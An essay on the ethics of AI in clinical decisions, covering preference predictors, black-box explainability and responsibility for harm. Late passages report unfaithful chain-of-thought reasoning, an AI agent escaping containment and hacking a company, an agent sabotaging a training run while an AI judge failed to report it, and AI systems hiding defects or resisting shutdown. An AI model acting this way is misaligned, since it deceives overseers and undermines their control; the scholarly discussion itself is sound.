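Language models have reached similar figures. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments after seeing samples of earlier choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, that the 70% figure came from data in which people's preferences were much alike, and that it was unclear whether models could predict choices that reflect individual differences, which are what S's family is arguing about.

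Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that accuracy of around 85% would be much better than that of most surrogates if it carried over to medicine. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If patients repeated their answers about treatment 80% of the time, the equivalent accuracy would be 68%, the same as the surrogates'.

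Personalised tools for predicting patients' choices about life support are at an early stage. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes one under development that learns a person's priorities by taking them through scenarios. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, the researcher behind a project at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, hopes for models that are right about two-thirds of the time.

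### Which mistakes matter

Even if a predictor were clearly more accurate overall than relatives, that would not settle which to rely on. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If the other 25% would, a rule that withdraws treatment from everyone in this condition would be right 75% of the time but wrong for everyone in the minority. Hypothetical relatives who are right 70% of the time, whatever the patient wanted, would be less accurate overall but right for 70% of that minority.

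| For 1,000 patients | Correct | Dies despite wanting treatment | Kept alive despite wanting to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that withdraws treatment from everyone | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Relatives | 700 | 75 | 225 |

The rule is more accurate, but under it more than three times as many patients die against their wishes. Keeping someone alive against her wishes is also a serious wrong, but doctors can still correct it. A hospital could reduce the number of deaths against patients' wishes by withdrawing treatment only when the predictor was, say, 95% confident, but families would then get no guidance from it in many of the cases where they need it. The stroke study suggests that real relatives may be worse than these invented ones at recognising unusual patients.

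Some groups may also be overrepresented in the minority. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects historical mistrust and cultural differences. A predictor that uses race might mistake a patient's fear of neglect for a settled wish to have every treatment, while one that ignores race might apply the majority's preferences to her.

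### Checking a prediction

If S never recovers, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. Researchers can instead test a predictor against healthy people's answers to imagined cases, which is how they test relatives' predictions. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing the predictions with the preferences these people state shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

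Accuracy on these tests has a ceiling because people don't always give the same answer twice. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of preferences about future treatment at 60–80% and argues that nobody can validate a predictor beyond that limit. The exact limit depends on why answers change. If each person has a settled preference and states it correctly with probability *q* each time, independently, two yes-or-no answers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 60–80% then implies that *q* is between about 72% and 89%, so a predictor that always found the settled preference would match people's stated answers only that often. Relatives' 68% accuracy looks less poor against that ceiling than against 100%.

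Testing on real patients introduces another bias. The Harborview researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can say what she wanted. If a hospital acted on a mistaken prediction that a patient would refuse treatment, she would usually die and the mistake would go undetected, as happens with a wrong prognosis. Researchers could avoid this by recording predictions without showing them to anyone, but survivors would still be an unusual group, and illness may have changed what they want.

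Earp and colleagues now say that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led her to choose differently. A patient terrified of needles, for example, might have refused an infusion that she had every other reason to want. On this view, a test that compares predictions with stated choices would count some good predictions as errors.

### Does accuracy amount to respect?

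Critics of the first premise say that autonomy concerns who decides as well as what they choose. If S were awake and software predicted with 99% confidence that she would refuse the feeding tube, her doctors would still have to ask her. Diaz Milian (2025) endorses a similar criticism from the ethicist Annoni, who argues that personalised predictors risk reducing decisions to the patient's presumed preferences.

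S can no longer decide, and her husband's choice is not her own unless she appointed him. The objection therefore protects written instructions and chosen surrogates much better than it protects whoever happens to be next of kin. Patients may not insist on involving their families. Earp and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that only 21.8% still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. To avoid the problem, Diaz Milian and a co-author propose using the predictor to help a person write a living will while she is well. If she reads its suggestions, corrects them and signs, the result is her own decision.

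A second objection is that facts about other people are the wrong kind of reason for a decision about one patient. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin 2018) compares predictors with a puzzle from law. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and one company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city. Most American courts would not hold that company liable on the percentage alone, although civil cases require only that a claim be more likely than not. Sharadin then imagines a hospital that overrides a patient's written refusal of palliative care because 99.94% of people like her want it. Nobody has proposed this, but many readers will feel she has a complaint even if the hospital is more likely to be right about her preference than she was. He concludes only that anyone troubled by the legal case should be troubled by the medical one.

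The comparison is weaker when the patient left no instructions to override. A court that lacks good evidence can dismiss Jane's claim, but S's doctors have no neutral option, since continuing to feed her is also a choice. A relative who reasons that "most people her age would hate this" is also using statistics, but less carefully.

The personalised predictor partly answers the objection because it would use S's own words. Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family could read the email and judge how seriously he meant it. But the predictor faces a dilemma like the one in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient wrote plainly about life support, a search of her emails might be enough, and if she wrote only about work and holidays, the model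 has little evidence to predict from. The predictor is most useful between these extremes, when a patient made many scattered remarks that point the same way and no relative has seen them all.

A patient's past statements may also fit her present circumstances poorly. A healthy person may dread a disability that she would later learn to live with. The same problem applies equally to relatives' memories and to written instructions, which may be years older than the latest email. The problem matters less for S, who has no present wishes that could conflict with her old ones, than for a man with dementia who once said he would rather die but now seems to enjoy his days. Even a perfect prediction of what his former self would choose might not settle what his doctors should do.

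The last objection is that families have their own standing in the decision. They know the patient, may have cared for her, and will live with the outcome. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using predictors. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. A family's standing is a good reason to give relatives time, information and a say. It is a weaker reason to let them override what the patient is known to have wanted, and Earp and colleagues point out that the law in many places does not give them that power.

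### Informing, breaking a deadlock, replacing

A predictor that only informs relatives can be useful without being more accurate than they are. Suppose a relative and a predictor are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. They will agree in 58% of cases, and when they agree they will be right about 84% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the relative and the predictor make the same mistakes. This might happen with one version of the personalised predictor, which would learn partly from what relatives say about the patient.

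The objections about who decides and about families are weak against this use, because the family still makes the decision. The main danger is that the family may soon lose that authority. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if predictors worked well, relatives and clinicians might become morally or legally obliged to follow them. A hospital could at least ask relatives for their own view before showing them the prediction.

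A prediction has more power when it is used to break a deadlock. If S's husband and parents are equally reliable, their opposing views cancel out, and a predictor that was right 70% of the time in such cases would be better than tossing a coin. But families probably disagree most when the evidence is unclear, so a predictor might do worse in those cases than in tests. S's condition also leaves time for mediation, an ethics committee or a court, so the predictor should be compared with those rather than with a coin.

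The objection to relying on statistics is strongest when the people who have to decide are deadlocked. Parents who lose the argument because most young women would refuse the tube have learned nothing about what their own daughter would want. An email she wrote could give both sides evidence about her and might change their minds. A predictor could therefore help most in a deadlock by finding such evidence.

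Letting a predictor decide without involving relatives fully delegates the decision, and is justified only if the argument from accuracy overcomes all four objections. At present that argument fails even before the objections are considered, because no predictor has clearly outperformed relatives. The case for delegation is stronger when patients have no relatives, because the objection about families does not apply and the physicians who would otherwise guess seem to be less accurate than relatives. Even so, a doctor or guardian could use the prediction as evidence and still make the decision.

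The objection about who decides is much weaker if the patient chose the predictor herself. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor. If S had tried a predictor, seen what it predicted for her and signed a directive choosing it, following the directive would carry out her own decision. To choose well, she would have needed to know how often the predictor was wrong about people in her condition, which no study has yet measured.

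## Whether a decision must be explainable to be justified

If a preference predictor cites a patient's email, the family may be able to read it and judge what the patient meant. Many medical AI systems provide no comparable evidence to check. A deep-learning classifier, such as one that reads retinal photographs, adjusts a huge number of numerical weights during training until its outputs match the examples. Its developers understand the training procedure, but nobody can follow the finished calculation and say why it labelled a particular retina diseased. Such a system is called opaque, or a black box. Bioethicists disagree about whether a clinician can be justified in acting on its output.

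### Explicability and its two parts

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, compared six lists of principles for AI, 47 principles in all, with the four principles of bioethics. The four covered most of what the lists contained, but all six lists also called for people to understand AI decisions or hold someone to account for them. Floridi and colleagues therefore proposed explicability as a fifth principle, covering both how a system works (intelligibility) and who answers for it (accountability).

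Whether a system is intelligible is a separate question from who should answer for the harm it causes, and most of the dispute about black boxes concerns intelligibility. A company could publish every weight in its model and still disclaim all liability for errors. It could also compensate every injured patient without knowing why its software failed.

The case for making explicability a fifth principle is that the other four depend on it. Floridi and colleagues argue that people cannot tell whether AI is doing good or harm unless they understand what it does, and cannot make an informed choice to delegate a decision without knowing how the AI would act in their place. Tan and colleagues go too far when they claim that nobody can assess an AI system against the other four principles without explicability. The trial of IDx-DR produced evidence about benefit and harm by measuring how often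 the software missed diabetic eye disease, and the researchers did not have to explain any single result to do so.

### The argument from reasons

Applied to a clinic, the demand for intelligibility becomes an argument:

1. A clinician who acts on a recommendation must be able to give reasons for it.
2. A patient needs those reasons in order to consent.
3. An opaque AI system supplies no reasons.
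4. So a clinician is not justified in acting on an opaque system's recommendation, and a patient cannot validly consent to it.

Some professional bodies accept something close to the view that a decision must be explainable to be justified. Ursin et al. (2021) analysed seven white papers on AI from radiology associations. According to the French paper, a physician who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use the algorithm, even for a second opinion.

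The word "reasons" is ambiguous. It could mean an account of how the system reached its output, evidence that its outputs are usually right, or the considerations that make a treatment right for this patient. An opaque system certainly lacks the first, but the argument works only if clinicians and patients need it, and medicine has long managed without it in some cases.

### A drug that nobody can explain

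Ursin and his co-authors cite the philosopher Alex John London as an opponent of the demand for explanation. London argued in 2019 that much of medicine rests on observed results rather than understood causes. One of his examples is lithium, which doctors have prescribed for decades to stabilise mood, although how it works remains uncertain. He thinks that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing should count for more than explanation.

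London also points out that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials refuted this. Researchers expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one large trial, people who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. In London's view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it risks its patients' lives for little benefit.

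Lithium shows that valid consent does not require knowing how a treatment works. A psychiatrist can tell a patient that trials support the drug, that its side effects include tremor, and that he will need regular blood tests. The patient can consent on that basis. A well-tested AI system could come with the same kind of information.

But the comparison leaves out the psychiatrist's reasons for choosing lithium for this patient, which she can explain even though she cannot explain how the drug acts on the brain. An AI system that recommends treatments makes that choice itself, so the step that the psychiatrist can explain becomes opaque. London would reply that doctors' choices are opaque too, because doctors rely on associations they cannot fully describe and often rationalise their choices afterwards. That seems true of much clinical judgement, but a patient can still ask his psychiatrist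 whether she saw last week's kidney result, and her answer may change the prescription.

A well-known case from pneumonia care illustrates both sides' concerns. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

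London thinks the problem was the use of the model rather than its opacity, since the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care. He would use each system only for the exact task researchers have tested it on. This is good advice, but a test on past records would not have exposed the danger, because the patients with asthma in those records had survived. A trial in which the score determined admissions might have exposed it, but with some harm to patients, and reading the model's weights was safer and cheaper.

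### When a readable model is worth its errors

A less accurate model can still lead to fewer mistakes if doctors understand it well enough to correct it. Suppose an opaque model is wrong about 8% of patients and a readable one about 10%. If doctors catch a tenth of the opaque model's errors, 7.2% of patients still get a wrong result. The readable model does better only if doctors catch more than 28% of its errors. (This assumes that they never spoil a correct output.)

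The safety benefit of a readable model depends on a doctor checking its output before it takes effect. If a clinic delegates the decision, nobody corrects either model in time, and the opaque one harms fewer people. Delegation therefore weakens one of the main safety arguments for readable models. The remaining arguments concern how developers test a system before it makes decisions, and how auditors look for patterns of error and patients complain afterward.

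### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that explanation tools could justify trust in an algorithm. Such a tool is often a second algorithm that produces a readable account of the first, for example a heat map over an X-ray. But a doctor can't know whether the heat map shows what the first algorithm relied on unless she can also see inside the tool that drew it, so she faces the same problem with the second algorithm as with the first.

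They argue instead that a doctor may believe a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is software that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have checked the software's outputs against known solutions and experimental data.
- Its results do not depend on quirks of the model.
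- Methods like it have a record of success and failure elsewhere.
- Experts have judged and approved it.

They are less clear about transparency. They say their account does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

A process that is reliable overall can also be unreliable for some patients. Suppose software is right about 950 of 1,000 test patients, but about only 20 of the 50 who have a rare kidney disease. A doctor who relies on the 95% figure for a patient with that disease is trusting advice that is wrong more often than right. Testing by subgroup would reveal this if somebody had recorded which patients had the disease. Often the doctor needs to know how the software was tested rather than how it reaches its answers. In Tan and colleagues' ultrasound example, the buyer discovers that the developers trained the AI only on cardiology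 patients from general wards. She can see that this is a problem for intensive care without understanding how the AI works.

Durán and Jongsma do not think that a reliable result by itself justifies treatment. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both put safety first, and the prediction is not enough to determine which of them is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still saw reasons to fear such algorithms.

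### An AI that advises against surgery

Consider an invented patient, Helen, who is 74 and wants a hip replacement because arthritis has made walking painful. Her hospital's software returns "surgery not recommended" and nothing else. It might have done so for any of these reasons:

- It predicts that she may die during the operation because her heart is weak. A cardiologist might be able to reduce the risk, or Helen might accept it.
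- It predicts that surgery will not relieve the pain, which may come from her spine. She then needs a different investigation.
- It ranks options by survival, while she would trade some safety for being able to walk. The choice should be hers.
- Someone else's heart attack is in her record. The hospital should correct the record and run the software again.

Helen and her surgeon could not tell which of these applied just from knowing that the software agrees with experienced surgeons 95% of the time. Without knowing which, they could not respond sensibly, and she could not make an informed choice. The demand for reasons is justified here, although it was not for lithium's mechanism.

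She still needs much less than an account of the software's calculations. If the software reported a 4% chance of death within a month and a 70% chance of walking without pain, and researchers had tested those predictions on patients like her, she could weigh the operation even if the predictions came from a black box. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that the threat to patients' autonomy comes from a system that offers only one option, and that doctors need to explain the implications of the treatments rather than the algorithm. A hospital can therefore solve much of the problem by having the software give predictions instead of recommendations, though it would still need a way to discover the misfiled heart attack.

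If the hospital had delegated the decision, consent would also have given Helen little protection, because doctors need her permission to operate but not to decline to operate. She would have to base her claim to an explanation on justice. Ursin and his co-authors argue that people may demand a justification when a decision denies them care they could reasonably expect, since the decision may rest on unjust or mistaken grounds.

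### A fifth principle or a rule under the four?

The same article uses this claim to argue that bioethics does not need explicability as a separate principle. The radiologists' white papers called for explanations to avoid harm, justify judgements and build trust. Ursin and his co-authors place avoiding harm under non-maleficence and beneficence, informed consent under autonomy, and the right to a justification under justice. They worry that each additional principle dilutes the others and makes conflicts harder to work through. They regard explicability as an extra safety protocol for an unusual technology.

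The argument that the other four principles depend on explicability fits the view that explicability is a means of satisfying them rather than a principle itself. Hospitals keep accurate records because safe and fair treatment depends on them, but nobody calls record-keeping a principle of bioethics. To show that explicability is different, its defenders would need a case in which someone owes an explanation that none of the four principles requires. A patient with an untreatable disease may want to know how her doctors reached the diagnosis even though nothing will change. Her interest is real, but respect for her as a person able to understand her own situation seems to cover it. The question remains open, and *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* describes the status of explicability as contested.

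### Language models that give reasons

Most of these arguments date from a time when the typical medical AI returned a label or a score. A language model, though opaque, can give Helen's surgeon a fluent paragraph of reasons for advising against surgery. The new problem is that these reasons may be medically sensible but unfaithful, meaning that they don't name the factors that produced the output.

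Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ.

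Something similar could easily happen in a clinic. Suppose a referral letter says that the family doctor suspects gout, and the model agrees, citing the swollen toe and the uric acid level. If the letter's suggestion produced that answer, the model has only repeated the family doctor's opinion, and the specialist is wrong to treat it as a second opinion.

In *Walk the Talk?*, also from 2025, Katie Matton and colleagues tested models on medical questions. They changed facts in the questions to see which ones affected the models' answers, then compared these with the facts the explanations presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered. The problem therefore occurs in medical tasks, but the study does not show how often it would occur with real patients.

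Doctors' stated reasons, like software's, may not be what actually led to their decisions. But a hospital can run its software a thousand times on the same case with one fact changed, which it cannot do with a doctor. It is reasonable to expect more of software where checking is this easy.

Explanations also improve clinicians' accuracy less than one might hope. In a study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Good predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when heat maps were added as explanations. Deliberately biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heat maps. The difference between those two drops could be due to chance, so the heat maps did not reliably help clinicians notice that the AI was wrong.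 Explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers, so a persuasive written explanation might well be worse than a heat map.

### What each purpose requires

People want explanations for several purposes, and a system can serve one of them while failing another.

| Purpose | What the person needs | Must it be faithful to how the system reached the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one output | Specific claims to compare with the record, the patient and the medical literature | No, provided she checks them |
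| Consenting | The options, their likely results, and the evidence that the predictions apply to her | No |
| Contesting | The facts that decided her case, and what would change the result | Yes |
| Auditing | Error rates for different groups of patients, and the effect of altering one fact at a time | Yes |

A clinician can use the reason given for an output to check it, whether or not that reason produced the output. If a language model generates a warning that a patient's antibiotic, clarithromycin, interacts dangerously with his simvastatin, she can look up the interaction. The warning is correct even if something else in the record triggered it. Checking the stated reasons protects patients only against errors in what the output includes, so she also has to look for facts that it leaves out.

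Consent may require more detail for some decisions than for others. Ursin, Lindner and Ropinski distinguish four levels of explicability for informed consent in radiology and describe technical ways for developers to meet them.

Contesting a decision requires a faithful explanation of it. If the software tells Helen that her age was decisive when the cause was the misfiled heart attack, she will argue about her age and the error will stay in her record. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* recommends treating patients as partners in interpreting AI outputs, and Helen is well placed to help because she knows she never had a heart attack.

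Auditors should test a system's accounts of its own decisions rather than trust them. If a prescribing agent reports that it considered each patient's kidney function, an auditor can take a thousand stored requests, change only the kidney results from healthy to failing, and count how many decisions change. If hardly any do, the report is false for most of those patients, however sensible it sounds.

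## Who is responsible when a delegated decision does harm

An audit can show which fact led software to a harmful decision without settling who is responsible for the harm. "Responsible" has at least three meanings here, and a different person may be responsible in each sense. Moral blame belongs to someone who did wrong without a good excuse. The duty to answer requires someone to explain what happened, repair what can still be repaired, and change whatever caused the harm. Legal liability is an obligation, enforceable in court, to compensate the person harmed.

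People and institutions often owe an explanation or compensation for a harm without being to blame for it. A surgeon whose patient dies of a rare reaction to an anaesthetic may be blameless and owe the family no money, but she still has to explain to them what happened. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even though its managers did nothing wrong.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which somebody should answer although nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, whose makers cannot predict everything they will do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argued that neither its programmers, nor the officer who sent it, nor the machine could fairly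 take the blame. Applied to medicine, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had some control over the decision that caused it and could have foreseen the harm.
2. When software decides on its own, there may be nobody who had both.
3. When such a decision wrongly harms a patient, somebody ought to answer for it.
4. So there can be harms for which somebody ought to answer although nobody is responsible.

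Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. This requirement is harder to defend in medicine. Unlike an army, which kills on purpose, a clinic that harms a patient was trying to treat her, and doctors already prescribe drugs that kill a few people through reactions nobody could have predicted.

### One fatal renewal

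Irene, an invented patient, has taken lisinopril for her blood pressure for six years. In rare cases the drug makes a patient's lips, tongue or throat swell, sometimes after years without trouble. Patients who have had this swelling should stop taking the drug, because another episode could block their breathing. A state waiver allows Irene's clinic to use software that renews prescriptions without prior approval. In response to a question about side effects, she types that her lip swelled last week, probably because of some prawns. The software records a possible food allergy and renews the prescription for 90 days. Ten days later her throat swells and she dies. The doctor whose name is on the prescription was due to review it at the end of the month.

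The developer could not have predicted this conversation, but swelling is a well-known side effect of the drug. If the company never tested for it, or saw the software fail and launched anyway, it is to blame in the ordinary way. If instead it ran 500 test conversations in which patients mentioned swelling, and the software referred every patient to a doctor, the company has been fairly careful. But 500 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, so the company could foresee that a patient like Irene might die, even if it could not foresee her death in particular. Matthias's point about unpredictability is also weaker here than for a machine that keeps learning in use, because a company can freeze the version it has tested.

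The supervising doctor had no chance to stop the renewal. She would be to blame if she had read the conversation the next morning and done nothing. But her only fault may be letting the clinic put her name on prescriptions she would not see in time. That is a real fault if she understood the arrangement, but a different one from misjudging a swollen lip.

The clinic chose the software, decided that nobody would read requests first, and scheduled the review for the end of the month. It could have sent every mention of swelling to a nurse. Its managers did not need to understand the model to know that patients explain away their symptoms. They also could not assume that a widely used product would work for their patients. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites an outside test in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a common hospital tool, missed 67% of patients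 with sepsis.

State officials waived the rule that would have required a licensed person to review Irene's request. In Utah, the medical board's letter listed missed side effects among its concerns, so officials could hardly claim that nobody had warned them. They could defend the waiver by pointing to the access it gives patients, and legislators and voters can judge that defence. American states are generally immune from lawsuits over this kind of regulatory decision, so officials may owe Irene's family an explanation but not compensation.

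Irene answered the question honestly, and the clinic had given the software the job of interpreting the symptom. That she blamed the prawns is therefore a weak reason to add her to the list of those responsible, though the company's lawyers might want to.

If all these people took reasonable care, nobody may be to blame for her death. Whether that leaves a gap in responsibility depends on what "answer" means in the third premise. If it means accepting blame, the premise is false in this version of the case, as it is for an unforeseeable drug reaction. If it means explaining, repairing and compensating, the clinic and the company can do all three even if they did not foresee or control the individual decision. The argument seems to work only if "answer" changes meaning partway through.

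The family may still lose something through delegation. If a doctor had dismissed the swollen lip, Irene's husband could have resented the doctor's carelessness, complained to the board and perhaps received an apology from the person who made the mistake. He loses this when software makes the decision, even if the software makes such deaths rarer. A company that wanted to avoid blame might also find it convenient to ensure that no individual had made the decision.

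### Taking responsibility in advance

One reply to the argument is that people who choose to deploy a system take on responsibility for what it does. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) applies this reasoning to the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody directed each of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions, but OpenAI had instructed it to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore argues that calling the model "rogue" misplaces accountability.

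Because Irene's clinic chose to let software decide, the same reasoning makes it answerable but not necessarily blameworthy. If the risk was small, the alternatives were worse and patients knew what they were accepting, the clinic made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

People can also agree beforehand who will be responsible for what. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Proposals in medicine usually divide responsibility instead. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, would make developers accountable for design, performance claims and the disclosure of updates, health systems for local testing and training, and clinicians for appropriate use. It would also require a clinician to make every final decision about diagnosis and treatment, which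 would rule out the kind of delegation that killed Irene.

A framework that the American Medical Association released on 13 October 2026 does cover AI agents. As Kallur summarises it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, health care providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework isn't binding, but its criteria work quite well for Irene's case. The clinic had the authority to require prior approval and could have prevented the harm most easily. The company probably knew most about the software's failures, and its share of the responsibility would grow if it had kept them from the clinic. The doctor's name was on the label, but she had little authority, control, knowledge of the risks or ability to prevent the harm.

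But dividing responsibility can leave an injured patient worse off. Suppose a court values a family's loss at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to a start-up, 30% to a clinic and 10% to a doctor. In some states, including Utah, each defendant generally pays only its own share. If the start-up has gone bankrupt without insurance, the family collects $400,000. If the clinic had promised in advance to pay the full amount, the family would not lose the start-up's share, and the clinic would recover what it could from the others.

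Compensation does not have to depend on fault. New Zealand pays people injured by medical treatment from a public scheme without asking them to prove negligence, and in return they mostly give up the right to sue for damages. A fund for AI prescribing could charge a fee on each prescription renewal. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a serious injury, and each injury cost $1 million on average, a $10 fee would cover the claims. If the rate were one in 10,000, the fee would have to be $100.

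Nobody yet knows which figure is closer. Even with no serious injuries among 250 patients, the true rate could still be 1.2%, which would cost $12,000 a patient. An insurer would therefore have a financial reason to demand the evidence that Utah's pilot has not yet produced. The fee should also depend on each company's record, since a flat fee would make careful companies pay for careless ones. Even after a payment, the clinic would still have a duty to explain to Irene's husband why she died.

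### Could the AI answer for itself?

Blaming Irene's software would make sense only if it were a moral agent, meaning something that can understand moral reasons, act on them and answer for failing to. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a weaker notion of moral agency. They argued that an artificial agent can be a source of good and evil, and can be held accountable by being corrected or removed, even if it has no mind and is not responsible for what it does. On that view, Irene's clinic could hold its software accountable by withdrawing it. But the software would owe her husband nothing, and he would still need a person or an organisation to answer to him.

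A language model can write him an apology, but the apology is poor evidence of moral agency, since even the model's stated reasons for the renewal may not be the real ones. Sparrow objected that a machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory and writes mainly about AI agents in scientific computing, looks at what sanctions do and leaves aside whether AI is conscious. The threat of losing a licence affects a doctor's decision before she makes it, but software has no career to protect. Its operators can repair it after a death by retraining it or switching it off, but this gives it no personal stake in the next case.

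In some respects, repairing software works better than punishing doctors. A company can correct every copy of its software at once, whereas disciplining one doctor may teach the others very little. Fear of being sued also leads some doctors to order tests their patients do not need. The absence of deterrence therefore does not show that software is more dangerous than a doctor, but it does mean that something else has to prevent harm.

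DeBardeleben suggests that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. A second AI model is not necessarily an independent check. He describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge did not report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Likewise, if a clinic used two similar models to check each other's renewals, both might accept the story about the prawns.

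Penalties could deter AI systems if developers one day build ones that care about their own reputation or survival, which they might. But DeBardeleben warns that such a system might hide its defects or resist being shut down. A hospital would gain little from using one to prescribe, because the system would have a motive to conceal its mistakes.

*Beyond the Exam* argues that tests of performance do not address accountability, and that because AI cannot answer for its decisions as a physician does, some clinical decisions must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. This conclusion also requires that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. Implanted defibrillators are a counterexample, because they determine when to deliver a shock, but cardiologists and manufacturers answer for them.

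A legislature could also make an AI system liable, much as companies are, without treating it as a moral agent. The law would require the system to have its own funds or insurance. The company behind the system would supply the money, and it might put in as little as possible and use the arrangement to limit its own losses.

### The moral crumple zone

A clinic may have the opposite problem, in which someone takes blame they do not deserve. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

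One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly, with confusing information, after automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

A doctor who approves 200 AI renewals a day could easily become a crumple zone. Patients and courts can identify her, she has a licence to lose, and she probably has insurance. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a case that worries the AMA, in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and the physician cannot check what it used. A physician who signs off on such a recommendation appears to have had more control over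 the decision than she did.

Some doctors in this position deserve part of the blame. A doctor who accepts a fee for each signature, knowing she cannot read the cases, helps create the danger. An employee whose hospital requires her to use the software and sets her pace has much less choice. A doctor's share of the blame should match the control she had, including control over whether to take the job.

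When a doctor has more liability than control, a hospital can give her more control by assigning her fewer cases and letting her see the full record, or a legislature can reduce her liability. If only her liability changes, and she still reviews every renewal but has nothing to lose by missing an error, her review may become even more of a formality.

### What the courts have decided

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello of Stanford told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI that prescribes will bear the same responsibility. She said the courts have not settled this, mostly "because they have not been asked to yet". She also noted that most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot are low risk.

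Irene's family would have three main kinds of claim in an American court.

| Claim | Against whom | What the family must prove | What delegation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The doctor | Her care fell below the professional standard and caused the death | She may never have seen the request |
| Negligence by an institution | The clinic | It chose, tested or supervised the software carelessly | An employer usually pays for an employee's negligence, but software is not an employee |
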